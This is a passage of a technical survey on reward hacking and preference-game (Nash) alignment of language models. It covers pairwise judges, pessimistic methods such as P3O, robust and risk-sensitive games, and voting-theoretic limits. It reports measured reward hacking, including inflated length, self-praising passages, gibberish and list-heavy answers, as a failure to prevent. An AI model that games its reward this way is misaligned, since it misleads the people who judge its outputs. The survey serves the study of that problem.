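In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurements of reward hacking in text. They trained Qwen3-32B-Base, a 32-billion-parameter model, to write in Chinese. Their pairwise judge was a language model that wrote criteria, critiqued both texts and scored each one. From each group of responses to a prompt, the algorithm picked one at random as a temporary opponent. Responses that beat it received +1 and the others −1. For comparison, they trained the same model with GRPO on an ordinary reward model's scores.

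Jia and colleagues looked for two kinds of hacking: excessive length and passages explaining how well the text meets the request. The model trained with the pairwise judge wrote answers that were 31% shorter on average, and its self-justifying passages were 86% shorter. The model trained on scores had also produced gibberish early in training. It still scored higher on WritingBench, a public test (8.87 against 8.29), but lower on a set of prompts graded by a separate evaluation model that agreed well with human raters (2.83 against 3.84).

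The pairwise judge was less accurate than the reward model on fixed test pairs. On creative writing, it picked the better text 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the reward model. A judge's accuracy on existing texts is evidently a poor predictor of how well it resists reward hacking by a policy trained against it.

The study can't show that pairwise comparison was the reason, because the two training runs also differed in algorithm, the judges' training data and whether the judge reasoned in words. The pairwise algorithm also discarded prompts on which the temporary opponent won or lost nearly every comparison, partly to stop the policy from copying superficial features of an unusual response.

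People also compared a different pair of models, both first trained on example answers. Across 166 prompts, they preferred the pairwise-trained model on 28 and the reward-trained model on 18, and rated the two equal on the other 120. This difference could be due to chance. *UniCreative* (2026) also uses a pairwise judge for creative writing and gives resistance to verbosity as one reason.

Some pairwise rewards involve no self-play. *Writing-RL* (2025) rewards a model for beating a high-quality reference text. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses the probability of beating a fixed anchor response as the reward, and argues that a policy has little to gain from exploiting the judge further once it clearly beats the anchor. But the policy then has little to gain from real improvement either, which is probably what held back the policy that Munos and colleagues trained only against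 μ.

### Errors that only pairwise judges make

The order of the two responses can also sway a pairwise judge. In an image-generation experiment from *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), the judge chose whichever image came first in 62.5% of about 717,000 comparisons. A policy trained on these verdicts did 3.8 points worse than one whose reward used both orders.

The policy couldn't exploit the bias here because it had no control over the order, so the bias acted as noise. *Writing-RL* puts the model's text in the less favourable second position so that the text has to be better to win.

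### Nash training for images

In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied an algorithm derived from INPO to two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. For each prompt, the current model produced eight images. Five scoring models ranked them, and the images with the best and worst average rank formed a training pair.

The resulting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat the original in 78.5% of comparisons on one set of prompts, averaged over the five scorers. The version trained with online DPO beat it in 74.8%. But the same five scorers had also chosen the training pairs. A model that had learned to exploit them would also have done well, so the experiment can't measure reward hacking.

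Hu and colleagues also varied how strongly training pulled the model towards the reference policy and towards the previous policy, and got the best results when the two pulls were equally strong. They see the reference policy as a protection against reward hacking, but they tested with the training scorers, so the result shows only that mixing the two pulls optimises those scorers better. PairRM's preference for the penalised model in *RSPO* can be read the same way.

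### Why the studies disagree

Pairwise judging should help most when an exploit is easier to notice beside an ordinary response, as with a dark image or a paragraph of self-praise. A false step in a calculation doesn't stand out by comparison, and the judge has twice as much to check. Images and stories also rarely tie in quality, while two solutions to a mathematics problem often have the same correct answer.

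In self-play, this advantage shrinks as the exploit spreads. If a share p of the policy's responses contain an exploit, the probability that exactly one of two independent responses contains it is 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when half of the responses contain the exploit, but only 9.5% when 95% do. In the latter case, nearly all other pairs have the exploit in both responses, so the judge has no clean response for comparison. A fixed reference text would preserve the contrast, but it would be an opponent that never improves.

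The studies also differ in what they could detect. Researchers working on images and writing looked for faults they already knew about, such as darkness, saturation, length and self-praise. A policy that gave up one of these for an exploit nobody was measuring would have appeared to stop hacking. Kenton and colleagues could compare every final answer with the correct one, so any exploit that led to more wrong answers would have shown up, even one they hadn't thought of.

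## Can the game allow for errors in its own preference model?

Neither a KL penalty nor a χ² penalty accounts for how many comparisons support each of the preference model's predictions. Pessimism does this by evaluating a policy under the worst rewards or preferences that still fit the data. This is fairly simple with one policy and a reward, but harder in the preference game because the opponent can also exploit the uncertainty left by the data.

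### Pessimism about rewards

Many reward functions usually fit a set of comparisons almost as well as the best one does, and they can disagree widely about responses that annotators rarely saw. Let R be the set of reward functions whose loss on the comparisons is within a small margin of the lowest. Pessimistic training looks for

max over π of min over r in R of E[r(y)] − E[r(y₀)] − τ KL(π ‖ μ)

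Here y comes from the policy and y₀ from a fixed source, such as the reference policy μ. Without this baseline there would be no worst case, because subtracting any constant from every score leaves the predictions unchanged. This is a game between a policy and a reward function, whereas the preference game is between two policies. Every function in R gives a similar score to a response that has won thousands of comparisons, but if nobody has compared a response, some function in R scores it very low, so the policy does better by avoiding it.

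Gupta and colleagues note that for some choices of R the inner minimum has an exact formula, so developers don't have to train an adversary. A common approximation is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine them: the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose three models score an ordinary answer at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an unusual one at 3.0, 2.8 and −1.0. The unusual answer has the higher average, 1.6 against 1.0, but its lowest score is −1.0 against 0.9. Subtracting half the variance from each average gives about −0.1 for the unusual answer and 1.0 for the ordinary one. Both pessimistic rules therefore choose the ordinary answer, but neither helps with errors that the models share.

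### Pessimism in the preference game

The same idea carries over to preferences. Let S be the set of preference functions that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one. The pessimistic game is

max over π of min over π′, and over P in S, of P_τ(π ≻ π′)

The learner picks a policy, and its adversary picks both a rival policy and the preferences that will decide between them.

This breaks the symmetry that made self-play possible. The two sides no longer have the same options, so they generally end up with different policies. Self-play also can't reveal a worst case, because a policy draws with a copy of itself under every preference function in S.

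Gupta and colleagues show a more serious problem in a small example with three possible responses and no KL penalty. The data establish that y₁ always beats y₂ but contain no comparisons with y₃. S therefore allows any probability from 0 to 1 of y₃ beating each of the others.

Once the learner has committed to a policy π, the adversary can do no better than to play a single response, with the preferences that suit it best:

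| Adversary plays | Preferences it chooses for y₃ | Learner's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | y₃ always loses to y₁ | π(y₁)/2 |
| y₂ | y₃ always loses to y₂ | π(y₁) + π(y₂)/2 |
| y₃ | y₃ always beats y₁ and y₂ | π(y₃)/2 |

The learner maximizes the smallest of the three win rates. Putting probability on y₂ doesn't raise that minimum, so the learner splits its probability equally between y₁ and y₃, and the value of the game is 1/4. It therefore gives an untested response half the time, although the method is designed to avoid such responses.

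If the policy always gave y₁, the adversary could play y₃ and assume that y₃ always wins. The learner's only defence is to give y₃ as well, since a response always draws with itself. If y₃ in fact always loses to y₁, always giving y₁ beats the pessimistic policy 75% of the time.

More untested responses make this worse. With 99 of them, by the same reasoning, the policy is spread evenly over y₁ and all 99, so it gives the one response known to be good only 1% of the time. A KL penalty helps if it is large when the adversary plays rare responses. If the adversary always plays a response that μ gives one time in a million, the penalty is 1.38 at τ = 0.1, more than the adversary could gain. At τ = 0.008 the penalty is only 0.11, while the gain can be close to 0.5.

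The example also shows why the minimax theorem no longer applies. If the adversary had to announce its policy and preferences first, the learner could copy the policy and win half the time. Because the learner has to commit first, it can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time.

Pessimism about rewards avoids the problem because it has no rival policy, so an untested response can hurt the learner only if the learner gives it. A Bradley-Terry model would not help by itself, because a rival that can play y₃ could also pick a model in which y₃ has an enormous score.

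### Restricting the opponent

To fix this, Gupta and colleagues propose letting the adversary play only responses that the data cover well. In the example, this removes the last row of the table. The smallest win rate is then π(y₁)/2, so the best policy always gives y₁, and the value returns to 1/2.

For language models, they define coverage in terms of policies. Take any two preference functions in S and measure how much they disagree, on average, about pairs of responses from the data. For covered policies, the average squared disagreement can be at most C times as large. A policy always qualifies if it makes no response more than √C times as likely as it is in the data. The pessimistic policy π̂ then satisfies, for every covered rival π and under people's true preferences,

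P(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε)

where ε is the largest average disagreement on pairs from the data. The guarantee requires S to contain the true preferences, and it weakens quickly. With C = 4, which allows rivals to double the probability of any response, it promises a win rate of 46% if ε is 0.0001 but only 10% if ε is 0.01, a disagreement of one percentage point.

It also doesn't apply to rivals outside the covered set. If y₃ is really the best response, a policy that always gives y₁ loses to it every time.

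### The coverage that earlier theory needed

Earlier theory left the opponent unrestricted and required the data to cover more. Cui and Du showed in 2022 that solving such a game from a fixed dataset requires unilateral coverage: the data must cover the Nash policy against every policy the opponent could switch to. No policy in the example meets this condition, because y₃ appears in no comparison. Gupta and colleagues argue that small preference datasets cannot meet it, since they contain only a small fraction of the responses a language model can write.

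Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, applied pessimism to the KL-regularised game in two ways. The first subtracts an uncertainty term from each predicted preference. This term is large when preference functions that agree on the data can disagree about that pair. The second takes the worst case over a set of preference functions, as in the formula above. The second method has a sharper error bound and doesn't need an uncertainty estimate for every pair, but the first is easier to approximate, for example with several models.

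Their bounds balance how well the data cover a rival against how much is lost by considering that rival instead of the strongest one, rather than depending on the worst-covered rival. This makes their coverage condition more flexible than Cui and Du's. The payoff in their game is the log-odds of winning, which has no built-in upper limit as a win rate does, and they assume it is bounded.

When the data do have unilateral coverage, pessimism may be unnecessary. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) fits a preference function by least squares and solves the KL-regularised game for it without adding pessimism. It proves a bound on the duality gap that shrinks like 1/n with n comparisons, whereas the earlier bounds for pessimistic methods shrank like 1/√n. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the bound a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

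The faster rate comes from the KL penalty, which makes the equilibrium change smoothly with the payoffs. A small error in the preference function shifts the policy slightly, and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of that shift. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the result to games with several steps and leaves language models to future work. These guarantees don't apply when some responses are missing from the data altogether, so pessimism with a restricted opponent is most useful in that case.

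### P3O and PRPO

No one can search through every preference function for a language model, so Gupta and colleagues train one preference model as the adversary. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O), starts with the reference policy and the best-fitting preference model, P₀. Each step has three parts:

1. The policy changes so as to win more often against a moving average of its own past versions.
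2. The preference model changes so as to make the policy win less often, and pays a penalty for departing from P₀ on pairs like those in the data.
3. The moving average shifts slightly towards the new policy.

The objective, which the policy maximises and the preference model P minimises, is

P(π ≻ π̄) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + λ KL_data(P₀ ‖ P)

Here π̄ is the moving average, which developers can mix with the policy that generated the data. The last term is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, averaged over pairs from the data and weighted by λ.

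The penalty leaves the preference model free to change its predictions where data is sparse. Suppose P₀ gives a response a 70% chance of beating another, and the preference model can adjust each pair separately. At λ = 32, if the pair has the same weight in the policy's win rate as in the data, the preference model lowers the prediction only to 69.3%. If the pair has 100 times as much weight in the win rate as in the data, the prediction falls to 20%, so a policy that relies on an exploit that is rare in the data soon loses its advantage.

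The moving average shifts 0.25% of the way to the current policy at each step, so it mostly reflects policies from the last few hundred steps. The preference model can lower the win rate only where the current policy differs from this average. The preference model therefore penalizes whatever has recently become more common, such as longer answers, unless the data support the change.

Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization (PRPO) works the same way but replaces the preference model with a reward model, using σ(r(y) − r(y′)) as the chance that y beats y′.

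Neither algorithm solves the theoretical game exactly. Both replace the strict limit on the opponent with a penalty. They also maximise an upper bound on the intended objective, which need not maximise the objective itself. In the language-model experiments, Gupta and colleagues also gave the data policy no weight in the opponent, because it was similar to the reference policy. Those experiments therefore tested the adversarial preference model rather than the restricted opponent.

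A small simulation tested the restriction with three responses, 500 comparisons and an exhaustive search for the best policy. The restriction helped most when the under-sampled response was bad and almost absent from the data. When that response was good, methods without pessimism could do better with only a few examples of it in the data.

### Tests on summaries and an assistant

Gupta and colleagues first trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The policy had 770 million parameters, and the reward and preference models had 3 billion each. They then trained a general assistant on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with 8 billion parameters in every model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash compared each policy's responses with those of the reference policy.

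They compared P3O and PRPO with DPO, REINFORCE (a basic reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the reward model) and Nash-EMA. The comparison with Nash-EMA is the most informative about the game. Nash-EMA also trains against a moving average of the policy, but its preference model never changes, so it is close to P3O without pessimism.

| Method | Summaries | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | lower win rate, which fell with long training; longer summaries | stayed close to the reference policy |
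| REINFORCE | levelled off at a lower win rate; longer summaries | answers 40–50% longer than with P3O or PRPO, nearly all formatted as lists |
| Nash-EMA | levelled off at a lower win rate; longer summaries | about the same win rate as P3O and PRPO; answers 40–50% longer, over half formatted as lists |
| P3O and PRPO | highest win rates, with no decline; as long as the preferred summaries in the data | high win rates; use of lists closer to the data |

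REINFORCE showed clear reward hacking on summaries when its KL penalty was weak. Its win rate stayed near 100% when judged by the reward model but kept falling when judged by Gemini. Even with the settings chosen for the main comparison, it scored higher than the pessimistic methods on its training signal but lower with Gemini as the judge.

One conversation, in which a user thanks the assistant for a link to a photo of a lake, shows the difference in style. The P3O model replies that the user is welcome and that it was glad to help, while the Nash-EMA model gives a paragraph of facts about the Caspian Sea. When Gupta and colleagues told Gemini to value concise answers as well as helpful ones, P3O and PRPO did far better against Nash-EMA.

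These results are direct evidence that the game alone doesn't prevent reward hacking. Nash-EMA had a changing opponent and a bounded payoff, yet it still produced inflated answers. PRPO, which relies on a reward model, produced far less inflation once that model could become pessimistic. P3O did better than PRPO, so general preferences may also help, but the larger difference was between methods with and without pessimism.

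The choice of judge makes the summary results less conclusive. Gemini was instructed to prefer "very short and high quality summaries", which favours the methods that wrote the shortest ones. In one example, a runner who had a baby a year ago asks about pelvic and knee pain. Nash-EMA's summary mentions the baby, but the shorter ones from P3O and PRPO don't. Gupta and colleagues also used Gemini's judgments to choose each method's settings, so the judge wasn't fully independent of training.

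### A budget for changing the preferences

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also lets an adversary choose the preferences, but the adversary can change any prediction as long as the KL divergences from the original predictions, summed over all pairs, stay within a budget ρ. If the true preferences lie within the budget, the value of the game is a lower bound on how well the best policy does against any rival.

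The budget protects mainly against errors in close decisions. Lowering a 52% preference to 48% uses about 0.003 of the budget, while lowering a 90% preference to 50% uses about 0.51. With a budget of 0.2, the adversary can reverse many narrow margins but can't lower even one 90% preference to 50%. A change uses the same amount whether annotators have compared the pair a thousand times or never. If the preference model is confidently wrong about an exploit, this kind of pessimism may leave the error in place, whereas P3O can change a prediction freely when few data support it.

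Solving the game exactly is hard in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier version with four players: the policy, a rival policy, the preference function and a variable that sets the penalty for using the budget. They prove that the average policy approaches a near-optimal one at a rate of 1/√T when each prompt has a fixed list of responses. Without an extra condition, however, the proof allows a remaining error of at least ρ/(4τ). With the values from their simulation, ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, this error is at least 1, so the guarantee is empty. They say their experiments do not verify any of the guarantees.

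The simulation used 60 prompts with cyclic preferences, where one margin in each cycle was very narrow. When the training and testing budgets matched, the robust policy had a better worst-case payoff than the ordinary Nash policy on every prompt. The average gain was 0.031 at ρ = 0.2. But a policy trained with too large a budget, ρ = 0.4, did worse than the ordinary one on all 60 prompts when the preferences could change by only 0.05.

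In a second test, the policies chose among eight continuations of film reviews, and three simulated groups with different tastes supplied the preferences. For every combination of budgets in the main comparison, the robust policy beat the ordinary one at least half the time under more than 76% of the group mixtures tried.

The last test used the robust method to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with PairRM as the preference model. Three language models from other families then compared its summaries with those of a model trained by Nash-MD, at two training budgets. The robust model won between 57.7% and 73.2% of the time in five of the six comparisons and 49.2% in the other. Only the robust method allowed the preferences to change, but the two methods also used different opponents, which may account for part of the difference in results. Nash-MD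 played against a mixture of its current policy and the reference policy, while the robust method trained a separate rival.

The experiment also gives a rare measurement of how far a real preference model departs from a single score. On actual summaries, PairRM's preferences among three responses formed a cycle 1.4% of the time, and the best Bradley-Terry fit differed from PairRM's predictions by 3.1 percentage points on average. People's preferences may contain more or fewer cycles than PairRM's.

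### Risk-sensitive games

Horwitz and colleagues study a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose one response wins 60% of the time against every response the opponent might give, while another wins 80% of the time against three quarters of the opponent's responses and always loses to the rest. Both have an average win rate of 60%, so the ordinary game treats them as equal. A risk-sensitive game can instead score each response by its average win rate against the quarter of the opponent's responses it does worst against, which is 60% for the first and zero for the second. The other main option, entropic risk, gives bad results extra weight without a sharp cut-off.

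Self-play still works in this game. Adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the risk-adjusted payoff, so both players face the same problem and can use the same policy. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the game has a single equilibrium and that the final policy converges to it, as long as the risk adjustment doesn't distort the payoffs too much relative to the KL penalty.

They also prove that a small change in the preference model can change the equilibrium only slightly. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and no risk adjustment, changing every prediction by at most one percentage point changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.01. With a penalty weight of 0.008, the limit is about 1.6, which permits a large change. This limits the damage from small errors, but it doesn't steer the policy away from responses whose predictions have little support. If the preference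 model gives an exploit a 60% chance of winning against each alternative, none of its predicted results are bad, so risk sensitivity doesn't discourage it.

The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. A policy won a comparison only if a language model preferred its answer and a separate model rated it safer. The table gives the average win rate on the worst eighth of 100 prompts in each category:

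| Training | Random prompts | Helpfulness and safety conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, average win rate | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| IPO, entropic risk, setting 10 | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| IPO, entropic risk, setting 5 | 30.8% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| IPO, worst quarter | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| IPO, worst eighth | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

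Only one of these four risk-sensitive settings improved the worst results across all four categories, although Horwitz and colleagues conclude that risk-sensitive training does so. The other three were slightly worse than ordinary IPO on both kinds of harmful prompt. The reported uncertainties range from about 5 to 12 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The experiments also weren't designed to separate reward hacking from other causes of poor answers.

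### What pessimism costs

P3O has to train its preference model alongside the policy, whereas Nash-EMA only needs the preference model's predictions. On the summarization task, P3O's preference model was about four times the size of the policy. P3O also needs the original preference model, or a record of its predictions, to calculate the penalty. The robust game adds a trained rival policy. Risk-sensitive self-play avoids these extra models, but it has to estimate a risk from a limited sample of the opponent's responses, and for most risk measures the estimate is biased.

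Pessimism also replaces one tuning problem with another. Gupta and colleagues could leave the KL penalty close to zero, but they had to choose λ. They tried seven values for summaries and chose 32. For the assistant they tried 32 and 64 and chose 64. A low λ lets the adversary contradict preferences that the data support, while a very high one turns P3O back into something close to Nash-EMA. Ahmed and colleagues leave experts or users to set their budget, and their simulation shows that a poor choice can be worse than no pessimism.

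Even with good settings, pessimism discards some real improvements. Like a KL penalty, it treats a much better answer and an exploit the same way if neither appears in the annotators' comparisons. Recovering the good answer requires comparisons that include it, which exploring algorithms such as ENPO aim to collect. It makes sense to explore while people can still label new pairs and to use pessimism once the data are fixed.

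Pessimism also can't correct the mistakes of misled annotators, because every preference function that fits their choices contains the same mistakes. It can only allow for uncertainty about what the annotators judged, whereas debate is meant to improve their judgements.

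## What does the equilibrium guarantee if the preferences are measured perfectly?

Suppose P(y ≻ y′) is exactly the share of people who would choose y over y′, for every pair of responses. If the policy is unrestricted and there is no KL penalty, the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any rival when real people judge them. Even with perfect measurement, this guarantee doesn't cover how much people care about the outcome or whether they have judged correctly.

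### A lottery over responses

The Nash policy of people's actual preferences is the maximal lottery described earlier, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Voting theorists measure margins in votes instead of probabilities, but this only rescales the game's payoffs and doesn't change the equilibrium.

Indifferent people count as half a vote for each response. If annotators have to pick a winner, their choices still give the right payoffs as long as indifferent annotators choose at random. Some may pick the response they see first, so developers need to randomise the order.

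In an example from the same paper, five people rank three colours. Two put red first, then green, then blue, and the other three put blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner and the Nash policy always gives it. But red wins seven of its ten comparisons, while blue wins six and green two. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the reward maximiser always gives red. If green were removed, it would give blue.

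Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. PPO with a reward model learned to answer red almost every time, and self-play with SPO learned to answer blue. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, SPO gave each colour about a third of the time, while PPO converged on green. The task had one prompt and three one-word answers, so it shows little about longer responses.

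Blue isn't obviously the better answer. Everyone ranks red first or second, but two people rank blue last. If each person values a first choice at 1, a second choice at 1/2 and a third choice at 0, red averages 0.7 and blue 0.6. With these values, the reward maximiser does better for the average person, while the Nash policy does what the majority wants.

### When no response beats all the others

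If there is no Condorcet winner, voting theorists look for the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. In the table below, A, B and C form a cycle, and each of them beats D and E. Each entry is the percentage of people who prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
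| **A** | 50 | 67 | 33 | 51 | 55 | 51.5 |
| **B** | 33 | 50 | 67 | 51 | 55 | 51.5 |
| **C** | 67 | 33 | 50 | 51 | 55 | 51.5 |
| **D** | 49 | 49 | 49 | 50 | 95 | 60.5 |
| **E** | 45 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 35 |

The Smith set is A, B and C, and the Nash policy gives each of them a third of the time. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the reward maximiser always gives D, because D's large margin over E raises its average win rate. Yet a majority prefers each of A, B and C to D.

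*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a Nash policy never leaves the Smith set if no two responses tie. Suppose a policy sometimes answers D or E, and a rival gives only A, B and C, in the same proportions as the policy does. The rival wins half the time against the policy's A, B and C answers and more than half the time against its D and E answers, so it wins more than half the time overall. If the policy never gives A, B or C, a rival that always gives A beats it.

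The Nash policy may still leave out some members of the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in a single cycle, where the only equilibrium gives three of them with equal probability and never gives the fourth. A policy that randomizes over several responses can therefore still exclude those that a minority prefers.

### Which payoffs keep these properties

These properties don't depend on using the win probability itself as the payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace each probability q with a payoff Ψ(q) and work out exactly which functions Ψ preserve them, again assuming no ties:

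- The equilibrium always picks a Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if Ψ(q) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every q above 1/2 and Ψ(q) < Ψ(1/2) for every q below it.
- If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the equilibrium always stays in the Smith set if and only if Ψ also satisfies Ψ(q) + Ψ(1 − q) = 2Ψ(1/2).

The log-odds payoff, log(q/(1 − q)), meets both conditions even though it has no upper limit. The game would therefore follow majority preferences even without a bounded payoff, although the bound gives some protection against extreme scores.

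Within the Smith set, the choice of payoff affects only how often the equilibrium policy gives each response. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives C 67% of the time if the payoff is the win probability and 73% if it is the log-odds of winning.

### Matching the spread of preferences

If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the Nash policy always gives that response. Some researchers would rather have a policy that gives it 51% of the time, a goal called preference matching. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this goal extends to more than two responses. The target is then π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), where π(y) is the probability of giving response y and r(y) is its reward.

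Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff defined as a smooth function of the win probabilities always makes this target the only equilibrium. They assume that the same function applies to every pair of different responses, regardless of the target or the number of possible responses. A payoff that depends on the number of possible responses can make the target an equilibrium, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

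The theorem doesn't apply to games with a KL penalty. Koriyama and Liang showed that when the payoff is the difference in scores, r(y) − r(y′), the regularised game has the same solution as RLHF. This solution is the matching target when τ = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. Real reference policies are far from uniform, so in practice the solution would miss the target.

Matching isn't always desirable either. It makes sense for questions of taste, but on a factual question, if 30% of people prefer a false answer, a matching policy gives that answer 30% of the time.

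### How likely are cycles?

The game and the reward differ most when majority preferences form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a score can reproduce the direction of every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. Any cycle of more than three responses contains a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough to find out whether a cycle exists.

Three responses can be ranked in six ways. When Liu and colleagues drew the share of people holding each ranking at random, about 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle. If a fixed panel of at least three people ranks n responses, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

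For example, suppose three people each rank the responses completely at random. Any given triple of responses forms a cycle with probability 1/18. Three hundred responses can be split into 100 separate triples, which form cycles independently, so the probability that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%.

The probability of a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. For a panel of three, it shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner roughly ten times less likely. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences and that the game will usually produce a mixture of responses.

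The theorem's assumptions support a narrower conclusion. Its more general version uses the Luce model, in which each person builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining responses, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights λ. A random person then ranks y above y′ with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y′)). This is a Bradley-Terry model with scores log λ, so the preferences of the population as a whole have no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people. If the weights all differ and the list of responses is fixed, a large enough panel will almost certainly have no cycles.

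The theorem matters if the aim is to satisfy a small, fixed panel. It doesn't show that a large population's preferences are cyclic, and it gives no reason to prefer the game when developers want to know what people in general would choose. Liu and colleagues note that annotators usually rank only a few responses and that training stops before the policy collapses completely.

### Real cycles and apparent ones

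Real populations can have cyclic preferences. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard on a cycle in a large electorate. There is less evidence of cyclic preferences over language model responses. Ahmed and colleagues measured a 1.4% rate of cycles, but they measured it in PairRM, which is only a model of human preferences.

Noise can easily produce an apparent cycle. If a judge has a consistent ranking of three responses but reverses each comparison with probability e, the three results form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 9% when one comparison in ten is wrong. An error rate of 1.4% would produce as many cycles as PairRM did.

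With only one vote per pair, real cycles are hard to tell from chance. Three equally good responses appear to form a cycle 25% of the time, and the responses in the A, B, C cycle, where each majority is two to one, appear to form one only 33% of the time. Researchers need many votes on each pair, and more when the majorities are closer to 50%. A 51% majority takes about 10,000 votes to differ from 50% by two standard errors.

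Collecting more votes doesn't remove the effect of presentation order. The image judge mentioned earlier chose the first image 62.5% of the time. Suppose A, B and C are equally good images, and the judge always sees A before B, B before C and C before A. A would seem to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each with about 62.5% of the votes, however often researchers repeated the test. Showing each pair in both orders equally often would bring all three win rates back to 50%.

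A preference for longer answers, which Tsai and colleagues list among the known biases of AI judges, can create a cycle if length matters only when two answers seem equally good. Length alone can't, because answers can be ranked by length. Suppose A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, but C is the longest and A the shortest. A judge that can't see the small differences in quality picks B over A and C over B, but it sees the larger difference between A and C and picks A. Collecting more votes, with each pair shown in both orders, wouldn't remove this cycle. The Nash policy would mix the three answers, even though A is the best.

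If preference cycles are weak, the game may gain little over optimising a reward. Koriyama and Liang prove that when payoffs are close to a difference between two scores, the solution of the regularised game stays close to an RLHF solution whose reward is each response's average payoff against the reference policy. How close the payoffs must be depends on the penalty weight τ. At τ = 0.008, a departure of one percentage point in the win rate already exceeds τ, so with a weak penalty even small cycles can change the policy substantially.

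### How much average welfare the game can lose

Respecting majorities is different from making people better off on average, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the difference. The paper assumes that each person assigns every response x a value u(x) between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). People can disagree completely. The larger β is, the more reliably they choose the response they value more.

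An alignment method's distortion is the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half of the highest possible average value.

The bound for the game takes only a few steps. Since σ is steepest at zero, the probability of choosing x over y satisfies

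P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β(u(x)/4 − ℓ u(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

The inequality still holds after averaging over people and over the responses of two policies. Let x come from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average value. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero. The best policy's average value is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's. For large β, this factor is about β/2.

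The game guarantees the smallest distortion that any method can when each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF without a KL penalty is at most the square of the game's upper limit, and that its worst case is at least about β when β is large.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 0.1 more | Game's distortion | Upper limit for RLHF, no KL penalty |
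|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62.2% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 5.0 | 25 |
| 40 | 98.2% | 20 | 400 |

When the policy has to stay near a reference policy, the limit on the game's distortion doesn't change, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. For example, suppose β = 5, 97% of people value responses a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value only b, at 1. Then a beats b 71% of the time, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (3.6% versus 3.2%). If nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c, the reward model scores b above a. This does no harm if the policy can give c. But if the reference policy almost never gives c, the policy has to choose mainly between a and b. RLHF then makes it favor b, which is worth 0.03 on average, while the game makes it favor a, which is worth 0.194.

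This failure can occur only when the compared responses come from a source very different from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the responses come from the reference policy itself.

The ratios can also make small losses look large. In the example that sets the limit for all methods, a small minority values one response at 1, and the majority values all the other responses at almost nothing. If β = 5 and the majority values those other responses at 0.01, the best response is worth 0.025 on average and the others about 0.010. The ratio is 2.5, but the loss is 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the same amount to every valuation would leave all choices unchanged and bring the ratio close to 1.

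### When a narrow majority outvotes a serious harm

A single choice shows which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose everyone values response B at 0.9, while 51% of people value response A at 1 and the other 49% value it at 0 because it seriously harms them. A majority prefers A, but its average value is 0.51, compared with 0.9 for B.

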